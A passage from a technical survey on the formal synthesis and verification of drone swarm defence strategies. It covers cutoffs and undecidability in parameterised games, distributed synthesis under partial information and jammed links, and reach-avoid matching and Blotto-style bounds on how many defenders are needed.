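Under this restriction, the run can be replaced with a simpler game, which Bérard and colleagues call a parameterised vector game. Each drone becomes a token, and the token's location on the board records how many times each action has occurred on that drone, counted up to B. With one action per side and B = 2, each count is 0, 1 or "2 or more", so the board has 3 × 3 = 9 locations. All tokens start at the location where both counts are zero.

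The players take turns. System moves tokens until the specification holds, and Environment then has to move tokens until the specification fails. A player who can't do so on their turn loses.

Strict turns are fair even though Environment could originally interrupt at any time. Since order doesn't matter, Environment loses nothing by waiting until System has finished. If the specification is still false then, Environment can do nothing and win. Counts never go down, so no token returns to a location it has left, and the game always ends.

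*Synthesis for prefix first-order logic on data words* (Grange and Lehaut, 2024) gives a very simple example that can be retold as a rule for air patrols. Each drone's first action is to take off, its second is to land for good, and any further action has no effect. The specification requires that some defender is in the air exactly when some attacker is, so the defenders have to answer every incursion but may not keep a drone up when no attacker is flying.

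With two defenders and three attackers, the game can go like this:

| Move | Attackers parked, airborne | Defenders parked, airborne | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | holds |
| An attacker takes off | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | fails |
| A defender takes off | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | holds |
| The attacker lands | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | fails |
| The defender lands | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | holds |
| The same four moves again | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | holds |
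| The last attacker takes off | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | fails |

No defender is left to respond to the third attacker, so the defenders lose. The attackers do best by flying one at a time, because a single defender could respond to them all if they took off together.

With n defenders and m attackers, the defenders win exactly when n ≥ m. Each new incursion uses up at least one parked attacker, and the defenders respond with exactly one parked drone. Defenders who start with at least as many drones as the attackers therefore never run out first, but attackers flying one at a time exhaust a smaller force. The specification distinguishes only between "none" and "some" drones in the air, yet the outcome depends on an exact comparison of two numbers of any size.

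### A cutoff when the number of attackers is bounded

Bérard and colleagues prove that a cutoff exists when the numbers of attackers and shared drones (if any) are fixed and the number of defenders can grow. Beyond some number of defenders, System either always wins or always loses.

The proof follows one additional defender token through the game. If a location already holds K tokens, adding another there doesn't affect whether the specification is satisfied. (If the specification includes a condition of exactly K tokens somewhere, the argument needs K + 1 instead.) When System moves, its tokens may spread over the whole board, but with |L| locations, at least 1/|L| of them must end up in the same one. The additional token moves with this group. If the group splits on System's next turn, the token moves with the largest part.

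Every time Environment takes a turn, it has to move at least one token, and it can do this only so many times. With k_e drones of its own, k_se shared drones and |A_e| different actions, the maximum is

Max = (k_e + k_se) · |A_e| · B.

System therefore moves at most Max + 1 times. If it starts with at least

|L|^(Max+1) · K

defenders, the crowd still has K members after the last move, and the additional token has made no difference at any point. The same reasoning works in reverse when a defender is taken away.

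For the patrol rule, |L| = 9, B = 2, and K = 1. Each side has one action, and there are no shared drones. With one attacker, Max is 2 and the formula gives 9^3 = 729.

| Attackers | Max | Cutoff from the formula | Defenders actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 729 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 59,049 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.1 × 10^10 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 10 |

Each additional attacker multiplies the formula's cutoff by 81. For 50 attackers it is about 2.4 × 10^96, although 50 defenders are enough.

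Some of this excess is easy to remove. A defender's token can reach only three of the nine locations, because attackers never act on it. Using 3 in place of 9 reduces the cutoff to 27 for one attacker and about 10 billion for ten. Ten billion sizes are still far too many to check one by one. Bérard and colleagues leave tight bounds to future work. More complicated specifications also make B and K larger. The known methods for translating a formula into counts can increase its size triply exponentially or worse.

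The result shows that an algorithm exists, but nobody could run it for a serious engagement. Someone planning for ten attackers would do better to find a strategy for a few small forces and then prove by hand that it generalises.

The crowd argument also works with the roles exchanged. For a fixed number of defenders, the answer stops changing once the attacking force is large enough. Under the patrol rule, for example, ten defenders lose to any force of more than ten attackers.

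### No cutoff when both forces can grow

For two unbounded forces, a cutoff would be a pair of numbers (n₀, m₀) such that the answer is the same for all n ≥ n₀ and m ≥ m₀. The patrol rule has no such pair because, however large n₀ and m₀ are, some larger pairs have more defenders than attackers and others have fewer.

Bérard and colleagues proved this with a slightly more elaborate game, which System also wins exactly when it has at least as many drones as Environment. They note that the game is easy to adapt so that System needs at least k times as many drones as Environment to win, for any k.

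Suppose someone has checked every pair of force sizes up to 100 against 100 and found that the defenders win whenever n ≥ m. The theory does not allow them to conclude that this continues at 101. When the number of attackers is fixed, a finite number of checks can, at least in principle, settle the question.

A missing cutoff rules out one method of proof, but the set of winning pairs can still have a simple description. For the patrol rule, that description is n ≥ m, and the short argument about parked drones proves it for all sizes at once. The model with perfect shots has no cutoff either, but its defence also holds exactly when n ≥ m, and its inductive invariant covers every such pair.

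Software can search for such arguments. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, prove that synthesis with a parameter can be undecidable even when an algorithm can solve the problem for each fixed value. They built a tool for it anyway. The tool solves the problem for a few small values and uses a pattern in the solutions to write one program that contains the parameter. It then proposes an invariant and a measure of progress towards the goal, and checks whether they prove the program correct for all values. If the proof fails for some value, the tool solves that case too and tries again.

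One example is a robot that has to keep visiting both ends of a track of unknown length, while the wind may push it one step in either direction at each move. The parameters are the positions of the two ends. The tool may run forever, but any program it proves correct works for every value of the parameters. For the patrol rule, the corresponding invariant would be that whenever the sky is empty on Environment's turn, there are at least as many parked defenders as parked attackers.

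### Deciding whether any pair of sizes works

In 2019, the proof that no cutoff exists left open whether an algorithm can decide, given a specification, if *some* pair (n, m) lets System win when both numbers are unbounded and there are no shared drones. Grange and Lehaut (2023) proved in *First order synthesis for data words revisited* that an algorithm can decide this.

They first show that beyond a certain number of attackers, having more never hurts Environment. If System can win against m + 1 attackers, it can also win against m. This isn't true for small numbers, because a specification might, for example, demand that at least two attackers exist. The threshold is

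K · (d + 1)^(d·B),

where d is the number of different actions the attackers have. It doesn't depend on the number of defenders. For the patrol rule, d = 1 and the threshold is 2^2 = 4.

So if any winning pair exists, one exists with at most that many attackers. Once the number of attackers is bounded, the earlier cutoff also bounds the number of defenders. For the patrol rule, the limits are 4 attackers and 9^9 (about 387 million) defenders, so the search covers roughly 1.9 billion pairs. An algorithm can in principle solve the game for each of them.

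For a defence, however, the existence of some winning pair is a very weak requirement. Zero defenders against zero attackers satisfies the patrol rule, so the search would succeed at once. The specification can exclude this case by requiring at least 50 attackers, but then the planner might as well fix m at 50 and use the 2019 result.

A planner would rather know whether, for *every* number of attackers, some number of defenders is enough. Neither theorem settles this. An algorithm could check m = 1, 2, 3 and so on attackers in turn, using the cutoff each time to decide whether some number of defenders is enough. This procedure eventually finds an unbeatable attacking force if one exists, but otherwise it never stops.

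The theorems show that, above the threshold, each number of defenders has a limit on how many attackers it can handle, and System wins exactly when the number of attackers doesn't exceed that limit. The limit may be infinite or may lie below the threshold. A single frontier therefore describes the whole set of winning pairs above the threshold. For the patrol rule, the frontier is the straight line m = n, but the theorems don't establish that it is always so regular.

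### Hits and the order of events

The positive results so far allow at most a fixed number of shared drones and require a specification that ignores order, and neither condition fits combat well.

Suppose "arrive" is one of the attackers' actions. If nothing else can act on an attacker, the defenders cannot prevent it from arriving, so "no attacker ever arrives" is unwinnable whenever m is at least 1. The vector game has no map or physics to stop a drone from performing an action. Any such limits must be written into the specification, and an attacker can report a hit only through one of its own actions.

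One remedy is to share the attacking drones, so that the defenders can perform "hit" on them. If the number of attackers is fixed, the 2019 cutoff still applies. But Bérard and colleagues prove that synthesis is undecidable if all drones are shared and there may be any number of them. No algorithm can tell, for every specification, whether System wins with some number of shared drones.

In their proof, the two players run a computer program together, as in the earlier undecidability proof with memory drones. The value of a counter is the number of drones on which each side has acted exactly twice. The players raise the counter by each acting twice on a fresh drone, and lower it by each acting twice more on a drone already counted. The specification can test for zero by requiring that no drone has a particular record. A player who departs from this procedure loses immediately, and System wins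 only if the program halts.

In another of their games, System wins with every even number of shared drones and loses with every odd number, so this game has no cutoff either.

Even sharing drones would not be enough to express a defence. "Every attacker that arrived was also hit" holds even if the defenders hit the attacker after it reached the base, so the specification also has to express the order of events.

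According to the 2023 paper, if the specification can compare the order of any two events, synthesis is undecidable even when each side has its own drones and Environment has only one. System writes out the steps of a computer program as actions of its own drones, and the enemy drone, instead of fighting, approves each step or objects to it. The specification then checks whether an objection was justified. The problem remains undecidable even if the specification can express only that one event came immediately after another.

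In their later paper, Grange and Lehaut therefore allow comparisons only between events on the same drone. This is sensible because a drone can easily track the order of its own actions, while tracking everyone's would require instant communication with the whole swarm. They prove that if formulas may only refer backwards from a chosen event, it remains decidable whether some winning pair exists. Such a formula can require that every shot by a drone came after that drone's own authorisation, but not that every authorisation was followed by a shot. They conjecture that synthesis is decidable with the full order of each drone's events, but this is still open.

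As before, the number of attackers that the algorithm needs to consider depends only on the specification. The number of defenders it needs to consider also depends on the number of attackers, and the patrol rule shows that this dependence is unavoidable.

It may still be possible to prove that a particular defence works. But a planner who wants an automatic answer currently has to either use a specification too weak to express that a hit happens in time, or face a problem for which no general algorithm exists.

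### Checking two fixed templates

Verification is easier if both forces follow known templates and nobody has to find a strategy. The engagement then becomes a vector addition system, which counts the units in each local state. A shot moves one unit from "ready" to "reloading" and another from "near" to "down". An algorithm can decide whether an attacker can ever arrive for some n and m, because this is a coverability question.

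Such a system can also limit one number relative to the other. Before the engagement begins, a control process can create the forces by adding, at each step, either one defender or one defender and one attacker. This can produce exactly the pairs with m ≤ n. The lack of a cutoff is not a problem, because the algorithm works backwards from the bad states and does not check sizes one by one.

The difficulty returns when a unit's behavior depends on whether none of something is left. Suppose the defenders follow the rule "withdraw when no enemy is left", and the property is that no attacker arrives after they have gone. To apply the rule exactly, the model must test whether the number of remaining attackers is zero, which a vector addition system can't do. It can only allow the defenders to withdraw at any time, so the checker finds a run in which they leave while an attacker is still on its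 way. That is a false alarm, because the real defenders would have stayed. If the model may test two or more counts for zero, checking becomes undecidable in general.

Some less obvious rules also require a test for zero. In the model with perfect shots, all defenders act before any attacker moves. A vector addition system can permit a ready defender to fire but can't force it to. To enforce the order of play, the attackers would have to wait until no ready defender still has a near attacker to fire at, which is a test for zero. Without this test, the checker reports that an attacker reaches the base even when n ≥ m, because there is a run in which the defenders never fire.

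A known limit on the number of attackers solves this problem. If there are never more than 50, a controller with 51 states can track how many are left, including zero. The number of defenders can remain unbounded as long as no rule tests whether they are all gone.

Replacing the templates with free choices turns the check into a game on a vector addition system, in which two players take turns adding to and subtracting from the counters. The winner of such a game is undecidable in general, even though coverability on the same system is decidable. This is because an opponent can test whether a counter is zero, which the system alone cannot do. If one player claims that a counter is zero, the other can challenge the claim by trying to subtract one from it. The subtraction is possible only if the claim is false, in which case the rules can make the player who made it lose.

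Bérard and colleagues point out that this result does not carry over to their vector games, which are much more restricted. Each token can advance only a limited number of times and never goes back. That suits drones that take off once, or attackers that a single hit removes for good, but not a defender that keeps reloading, because a threshold of B = 2 means that its second and hundredth shots are recorded identically.

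## Teams with partial information and unreliable communications

In the games between two forces of unknown size, a commander sees every event and directs every drone. In a real swarm, each drone has only its own sensors and whatever messages get through, and an enemy can jam the messages.

The problem is still manageable when a single player has poor information. In the knowledge game, Eve doesn't know how many opponents she faces, but she can base her actions on a single set of possibilities that sums up what she knows. Two drones with different observations share no such set. One drone's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen and what it expects the first to do, and so on.

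### Two defenders without a radio link

This example uses the model with perfect shots again, with two defenders and two attackers. Every near attacker shows up on at least one defender's sensor, but not always on both. A defender can fire only at an attacker that it has detected itself or heard about from the other defender.

When the link works, the defenders share their detections. Defender 1 fires at the first attacker to come near and defender 2 fires at the second, so no attacker gets through.

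Without the link, a defender has to fire at the first attacker it detects. The other defender may have missed it, and a near attacker can reach the base right after the defenders' turn. Now let attacker 1 advance alone:

| Who detects attacker 1 | Who fires, with the link | Who fires, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Only defender 1 | defender 1 | defender 1 |
| Only defender 2 | defender 1 | defender 2 |
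| Both | defender 1 | both |

If both defenders fire, both are reloading when attacker 2 comes near, and attacker 2 reaches the base. No cleverer rule avoids this, because defender 1 can't tell whether it alone detected the target or both defenders did, so it has to do the same thing in both cases.

In the engagement claim, the strategy s therefore becomes a list of strategies, one per unit. If two histories h and h′ look the same to unit i, then sᵢ(h) must equal sᵢ(h′).

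Limiting the enemy's information as well doesn't restore the worst-case guarantee. If the defenders follow fixed rules, an enemy that sees nothing can still make the winning moves by luck, and the guarantee has to cover that case.

### Why no algorithm can always find a joint strategy

The two-defender problem is small enough to solve by hand, but synthesis for separate units is undecidable in general, as Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*. The problem is undecidable even for two units if each receives its own input and they cannot communicate. The specification is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events, as in "every alarm is eventually followed by a shot".

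Finkbeiner and Schewe's proof in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* uses a specification that requires each of two drones to write out the run of a computer program, one configuration after another, once it receives a start signal. The enemy chooses when to send each signal, and neither drone knows when the other received its own. If one drone is exactly one step ahead of the other, the specification requires it to stay exactly one step ahead. When the enemy has timed the signals this way, a wrong step violates the specification. Since neither drone can tell whether this has happened, each must always write the correct next step. The specification also requires both drones to reach the end of the program, so suitable finite-state controllers exist exactly when the program halts.

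The earlier undecidability proof for swarms of every size needed an unlimited supply of memory drones. Here there are only two units, so fixing the size of the force doesn't make the search for a strategy decidable.

A radio link between units may not help. Finkbeiner and Schewe let each unit read the other's output, but the specification requires the units to encrypt their outputs with keys that the enemy supplies to each separately, so neither unit can understand the other's messages.

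Synthesis is undecidable exactly for the communication layouts that contain an "information fork", in which two units each receive outside information that the other cannot fully deduce from what it receives. Two scouts that look in different directions and report to nobody form a fork. In a ring with two-way links where outside information enters at a single unit, synthesis is decidable for four units and undecidable for five. Synthesis is decidable in more cases when the specification leaves the content of messages open, because the units can use their links to pool what they know.

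### What a coalition can enforce

Multi-agent systems researchers often state the same question in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that team A has a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) uses such a formula to express that an autonomous taxi can drive so that nobody ever dies. For an engagement, A is one's own force and φ is "no attacker ever arrives".

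If every unit sees the whole state, an algorithm can check a formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in time polynomial in the number of global states. If the units see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, the problem is undecidable. Researchers had cited this result for years based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, until Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

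The proof needs only two team members, one opponent and the goal of never entering an error state. Each member observes a single yes-or-no fact. The proof again simulates a computer, but it stores the cells of the memory tape in different possible histories of the same length. A member who can't tell two neighbouring histories apart has to make the same move in both, which carries information from one cell to the next. The team can avoid the error state forever exactly when the computer never halts.

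The property is therefore no more complicated than the safety properties used for swarms. However, the model is highly artificial, and the theorem does not establish whether the question is easy for a particular defence.

### Restrictions that make the search decidable

One restriction is to order the units so that each knows everything the units below it know. An algorithm can then solve the game as if the best-informed unit made all the moves, and discard the solutions that the others couldn't carry out. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, credit this result to Peterson and Reif (1979), who also proved that the running time grows as an n-fold exponential for n players. For three players, this is a function such as 2^(2^(2^x)), which is about 10^77 at x = 3.

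Berwanger and colleagues show that the order may change during play. It may even lapse for a while, provided that it always returns and the goal depends only on things every player can observe. A swarm therefore still needs reliable reports up the chain. If jamming permanently blocks one scout's reports, that scout may know things that no other drone knows, and the order no longer holds. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, extend these results to coalition formulas. They remark that some form of hierarchy seems inherent to all the decidable cases with perfect memory.

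Limiting memory also makes verification possible. According to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013), checking what a team can enforce with a fixed amount of memory is no harder than with none, but allowing any finite amount is as hard as allowing unlimited memory. Real drones have finite memory, but the analyst has to choose the limit in advance, and if the search fails, slightly more memory might still have been enough. The search is also large. A single drone with ten memory states, four possible observations and five actions has 50^40, or about 10^68, possible controllers.

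The third option is to make information common to the team. Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, prove decidability for teams guided by a "virtual supervisor", which receives every member's observations and tells each one what to do. This again requires a central commander and links that never fail. The coalition that didn't know its own size similarly had common information, since all its agents saw the same sequence of vertices.

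Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, require only that every agent can see every action. Verification is then 2EXPTIME-complete, so it may take doubly exponential time. Each member of a swarm would have to see every action by friend and enemy, which smoke, terrain or decoys could prevent. Even when the verification question is decidable, the answer may be "no". For example, making shots public wouldn't save the two defenders, because they fire at the same moment.

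Designers can also write some units' programs by hand. Finkbeiner and Schewe point out that fixing one unit's program can remove an information fork, as it does in the five-unit ring. An algorithm can then find programs for the remaining units or prove that none exist. Such a proof holds only for the programs already fixed, so the designers may have to change those and try again.

### A link that always delivers something

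Jamming usually makes a link unreliable rather than cutting it completely. In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) determined exactly when synthesis is decidable for two units joined by such a link. In every round, each unit sends the other a message, and at least one of the two arrives. Synthesis from LTL specifications is undecidable in this setting, even though a message may contain everything its sender has seen and heard.

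The difficulty is that the sender gets no acknowledgement. One round has three possible outcomes:

- Only drone 1's message arrives.
- Both messages arrive.
- Only drone 2's message arrives.

Drone 2 receives a message in both of the first two cases, so it can't tell them apart, and drone 1 can't tell the last two apart. The three cases therefore form a chain in which neighbours look the same to one of the drones. In the next round each case splits into three, and the resulting cases form a longer chain. After r rounds the chain has 3^r cases, or 59,049 after ten rounds.

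Bollig and colleagues use this chain as the memory of a counter machine. The drones' outputs mark some of the cases, and marking a fraction 3^(−c) of them represents a counter value of c. To add one, the drones keep the number of marked cases the same while the total triples. Neither drone knows the count, but the specification compares their outputs in every case, and neighbouring cases share one drone's output, so these local comparisons keep the whole chain correct. Uncertainty about message delivery is enough for this proof, so it needs no inputs, unlike Pnueli and Rosner's proof, which needed separate inputs for the two units.

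### Which links make synthesis decidable

On some links, certain patterns of message loss cannot occur. To describe these restrictions, Bollig and colleagues place the chain along the interval from 0 to 1. Each round divides the current segment into thirds, and the outcome of the round selects one of them. An infinite pattern of deliveries and losses therefore determines a single point.

If a finite automaton can recognise the allowed patterns, synthesis is decidable exactly when the points of those patterns form a nowhere dense set, meaning that the set's closure contains no interval of positive length. For the radio, this means that whatever has happened so far, some finite sequence of deliveries and losses cannot come next.

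| What is certain about the link, besides one delivery per round | Synthesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | undecidable |
| Both messages always arrive from some unknown round on | undecidable |
| The two messages never both arrive | decidable |
| Drone 1's message arrives at least once in every ten rounds | decidable |

Knowing that the jamming will eventually stop doesn't help, because any finite pattern of losses can still occur first. If exactly one message arrives per round, the middle third is removed every time, which leaves the Cantor set, which is nowhere dense. Each drone then always knows what happened, because it receives a message exactly when its own is lost.

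The condition is equivalent to one about consensus, a basic problem in distributed computing. Suppose each drone has spotted a target and both must settle on the same one of the two. With no further restriction on the link, they can't do this in any fixed number of rounds. At one end of the chain, drone 1 has heard nothing and must choose its own target because it knows of no other. At the other end, drone 2 must choose its own. But the drones must agree in every case, and one drone makes the same choice in any two neighbouring cases, so the choice can't change anywhere along the chain. If the link rules out some pattern, the chain has a gap where the choice can change.

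Synthesis is decidable exactly when consensus is repeatedly solvable in bounded time, meaning that after any history of the link, the drones can start again with new proposals and agree within some fixed number of rounds. They can then also agree on a drone whose message has got through. This gives them a hierarchy of information, though it is delayed and its order may change. The chain breaks into pieces too short to hold arbitrarily large counters. For every such link, the procedure either constructs the two programs or establishes that none exist. Bollig and colleagues checked their main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

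Acknowledgements make a large difference. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) began a line of work in which both units immediately learn which messages arrived. In that setting, synthesis is decidable exactly when there is a fixed limit on the number of consecutive rounds without a delivery. A link that delivers something every round meets this condition. Under jamming, however, acknowledgements can also be lost.

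A strong jammer can also block communication in both directions in the same round, which the 2026 model excludes. Allowing this wouldn't make the general problem decidable, since a specification could exempt every run that contains such a round.

### Checking a controller that already exists

All these theorems limit the search for a strategy, but if each drone already has a finite-memory controller, a model checker can still verify a fixed number of drones against a fixed number of attackers.

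Partial information then needs no special treatment, because each controller already acts only on what its drone observes. The global state records every unit's condition, every controller's memory and any messages in transit. The checker explores every move the attackers could make, every detection the sensors could miss and every message the jammer could block. It would quickly find the run in which the two defenders that fire on sight both detect attacker 1.

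The model must limit how many messages can wait for delivery, because with reliable queues of unlimited length, even checking fixed controllers is undecidable. Memory also makes verification harder, since ten bits per drone multiply the number of states for 50 drones by 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150.

Despite the theorems, people can also design a joint strategy themselves and prove that it works, as with the relay drones verified in Coq, which see only their own surroundings. But no algorithm can come up with something like those drones' warning lights in every case.

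## Engagements that can be reduced to duels or head counts

Exhaustive checking fails for large engagements because any unit's behaviour may affect any other unit. But some engagements split into separate duels, and in others only the number of units at each location matters. In those cases a worst-case guarantee can cover the whole engagement with a modest amount of computation, even with 50 drones on each side.

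### Matching defenders to attackers

In a reach-avoid game, attackers try to reach a target area and defenders try to intercept them. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, 2016) studies such games on a flat area with obstacles. Each drone has a maximum speed but can turn instantly, and each can observe the positions of all the others. A defender captures an attacker by coming within a fixed distance of it.

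For one defender and one attacker, a numerical method can determine who wins from any pair of starting positions. If the defender wins, the method also provides a strategy that works whatever the attacker does.

To combine the duels, one draws a line between each defender and every attacker it can certainly stop, then selects as many lines as possible without using any drone twice. This selection is a maximum matching, which fast algorithms can find. If it has r lines, the defenders can stop at least r attackers.

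Suppose three defenders face four attackers:

| Defender | Attackers it can certainly stop |
|---|---|
| D1 | A1, A2, A3 |
| D2 | A1 |
| D3 | A1, A2 |

If D1 goes after A1, D2 has no attacker left to stop, and the defenders can be sure of only two captures. The maximum matching sends D1 to A3, D2 to A1 and D3 to A2, so at most one attacker gets through. If D3 could stop only A1, it would compete with D2 for that attacker, and the maximum matching would have two lines.

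The guarantee holds against every joint plan by the attackers, including feints, because each defender's strategy depends only on its own position and that of its assigned attacker, and the other attackers can't block the defender or shoot it down. In the model with perfect shots, every defender can stop every attacker, so the size of the maximum matching equals the number of units in the smaller force.

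The defenders can also recompute the matching as the drones move. Chen and colleagues show that it never shrinks as long as each matched defender keeps to its winning strategy. It may grow if the attackers play badly. In one simulated game of four against four, the attackers took the shortest route around the obstacles, and the matching grew from three pairs to four.

### What 50 against 50 costs

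A duel in the plane has four dimensions, two coordinates for each drone. The full game between 50 defenders and 50 attackers has 200.

| | 2,500 separate duels | One joint game |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 4 each | 200 |
| Grid points, with 45 per dimension | 4.1 million each, 10 billion in total | 4 × 10^330 |

Chen and colleagues computed one duel on a grid of this size in about 30 minutes on a laptop. At that rate, 2,500 duels would take 52 days. But if all the drones on a team have the same maximum speed, one computation covers every duel, because the duels differ only in where the drones start. Since the grid makes the result approximate, a strict guarantee needs a safety margin for duels that are nearly even.

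This worst-case guarantee covers a whole engagement that is far too large to check exhaustively, but it applies only to known starting positions. To get a guarantee before the attack begins, a planner has to consider every formation in which the attackers might arrive.

The defenders must also agree on the matching. If they all have the same complete picture, each can compute the same matching without sending a message. If their pictures differ, two defenders may go after the same attacker. An auction can resolve such conflicts, but *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to plan without communication, points out that auctions take several rounds of messages while the intruders close in.

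The method still works with outdated information if the delay is short. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) assume each defender sees the other drones after a constant, known delay. They determine which duels the defender still wins, then apply the same matching. Their proof requires defenders to be faster than attackers and the capture radius to exceed the distance an attacker can fly during the delay. If attackers fly at 20 metres per second and the delay is half a second, the radius must be more than 10 metres. With a smaller radius, a defender might reach the place where it last saw the attacker, find the attacker out of range, and chase it forever.

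### Why the matching is too pessimistic

A matching may underestimate the defence, because two defenders can sometimes stop an attacker that neither could stop alone.

Suppose two defenders stand 100 metres apart on a long straight perimeter. An intruder is 60 metres out, opposite the midpoint between them, and all three move at 10 metres per second. Against the left defender alone, the intruder can get through by heading for a point 20 metres right of the midpoint, because it flies about 63 metres while the defender has to cover 70. By symmetry, it can also beat the right defender alone.

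The two defenders can stop the intruder together by moving towards each other. They meet after five seconds, so by then one of them must have been directly opposite the intruder. The intruder can't have come more than 50 metres closer in that time, so it is still outside the perimeter. Once opposite, that defender can match the intruder's sideways movements until it arrives. The matching for this game has no lines, although the defenders can certainly stop the intruder.

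*Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (Shishika, Paulos and Kumar, 2019) uses such pincer movements in a team strategy. The defenders move along the edge of a convex target, outnumber the intruders and are at least as fast. All players see everything, and each defender can capture only one intruder.

The first step is to calculate how many intruders are certain to get through. For each pair of defenders, this means counting the intruders that can reach the midpoint between them before either defender does. If there are three such intruders and only one other defender between the pair, at least two intruders get through, because the outer defenders arrive too late and the inner one can capture only one. The surplus for that stretch is therefore two, and Q is the largest total surplus over any set of non-overlapping stretches. The intruders have a strategy that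 gets at least Q of them through, whatever the defenders do.

The defenders can also make sure that no more than Q intruders get through if one further condition holds. They first give up on Q suitably chosen intruders. In every stretch, the remaining intruders that could beat each of the two outer defenders in a separate duel may then outnumber the inner defenders by at most one, because the outer defenders can stop one extra intruder with a pincer. If this condition holds, exactly Q intruders get through when both sides play optimally. Both teams' strategies can be computed in polynomial time.

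A pincer can even lead to two captures where the matching would guarantee only one. Suppose neither defender can stop intruder 1 alone, but either could stop intruder 2. As the defenders close in, intruder 1 comes within reach of one of them, and the other can still stop intruder 2.

Shishika and colleagues compared the two methods for 40 defenders and 39 intruders, using 10,000 random starting configurations for each of several distances. At one distance, their method put the number of intruders that get through at about 20 on average. In the worst configuration, the matching bound was 15 intruders higher than their method's result.

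Matching can account for teamwork by treating small groups of defenders as additional players. *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019) gives an example with five defenders and six attackers in which two single defenders and one pair guarantee three captures.

In three dimensions, capturing an attacker never requires more than three defenders, provided that every defender is faster than every attacker. *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (Vijay, 2026) builds on this earlier result. Fifty defenders can form 20,875 groups of one, two or three, so there are about a million small games to solve against 50 attackers. The difficulty is choosing groups that don't share members. The method it uses matches single defenders first, then pairs, then trios, and guarantees only a third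 of the maximum possible number of captures.

Two matchings of the same size can also perform quite differently. One may send a defender on the left after an attacker on the right and vice versa, when both could have stayed on their own side. In Vijay's simulations, three defenders faced ten attackers. Among matchings of equal size, choosing the one with interceptions farthest from the target raised the average number of captures from 3.20 to 3.91. Three defenders can be matched to at most three attackers, so some defenders must have made more than one capture.

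*Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (2025) calculates what percentage of a long series of intruders a single defender can capture. But those intruders always fly straight at the centre of the target, so the percentage isn't a guarantee against an enemy that picks its own route.

All these guarantees, except the one for Chen and colleagues' general method, assume that defenders are at least as fast as attackers. A faster attacker may win every duel, which leaves the matching empty, but a well-placed team of defenders might still stop it. *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026) analyses such an attacker in the special case where it starts right next to a guarded part of the boundary.

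### How many defenders each attacker requires

In the classic Colonel Blotto game, two commanders distribute their forces over several locations, and the larger force wins each location. *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (Shishika, Guan and colleagues, 2021) adds movement between locations along one-way or two-way links. In each step, the defenders move by at most one link, and the attackers see the result before making their own moves. The attackers win if they ever outnumber the defenders at any location. Neither side loses any forces, and each has a central commander.

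Suppose all m attackers gather at a location with d possible next moves, including staying put if the map allows it. They choose only after the defenders have moved, so the defence needs m defenders at each of the d possible destinations, or at least d × m in total.

On a one-way ring where units may either wait or advance, d is 2, and two defenders per attacker are enough if one starts at the attacker's location and the other starts one location ahead. Both defenders then advance whenever the attacker does and wait otherwise.

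Other maps require more than d defenders per attacker, because the defenders also have to reach their next positions in time. Shishika and colleagues give a map of five locations where d is 3 but the attackers win if there are fewer than four defenders per attacker.

Guan, Shishika and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation*, calculate the critical resource ratio, the exact number of defenders needed per attacker on a given map. For each location where the attackers might gather, they find all the distributions of defenders that are safe for one step. They then keep only those from which the defenders can reach another safe distribution wherever the attackers go next, and repeat this check. Once it removes no more distributions, those that remain are safe forever, and the one with the fewest defenders gives the ratio. The calculation assumes that the defenders can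 choose their initial positions after seeing the attackers'.

The calculation only has to consider attackers who move together, because splitting up gives them no advantage. Suppose a team of four defenders can hold off one attacker indefinitely by always keeping at least one member at its location. Against m attackers, the commander assigns a separate team of four to each. Every attacker then always has a defender from its assigned team beside it, so the attackers can't outnumber the defenders anywhere, however they split up or regroup. A calculation with one attacker therefore gives a guarantee for every m. With fewer than the critical number of defenders per attacker, the attackers can win by staying together.

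The ratio can change a lot with the map. These are results from Guan and colleagues for five locations:

| Map | Defenders needed per attacker |
|---|---|
| One-way ring, no waiting | 1 |
| Same ring with one link made two-way | 5 |
| A second link also made two-way | 4 |
| One two-way link, and units may wait at one location | 3 |

On the one-way ring, everyone has to advance in every step, so a single defender can keep pace with the attacker. A single two-way link gives the attacker a choice and raises the required force fivefold, so an error in the map can invalidate the guarantee.

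Drones in open air have many more choices of move. On a square grid where a drone can stay in its cell or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, d is 9. If the defence has to hold every cell, it needs at least nine defenders per attacker. It needs fewer if it only has to hold some cells, such as the entrances to a base.

The amount of computation depends on the number of locations, not the number of drones. The calculation relies on basic moves in which each location sends its whole force to a single destination. With 20 locations and three options at each, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, such moves. There is also no proof that the sets always stop shrinking after finitely many rounds, although they did so quickly on all the two-way maps that Guan and colleagues tried.

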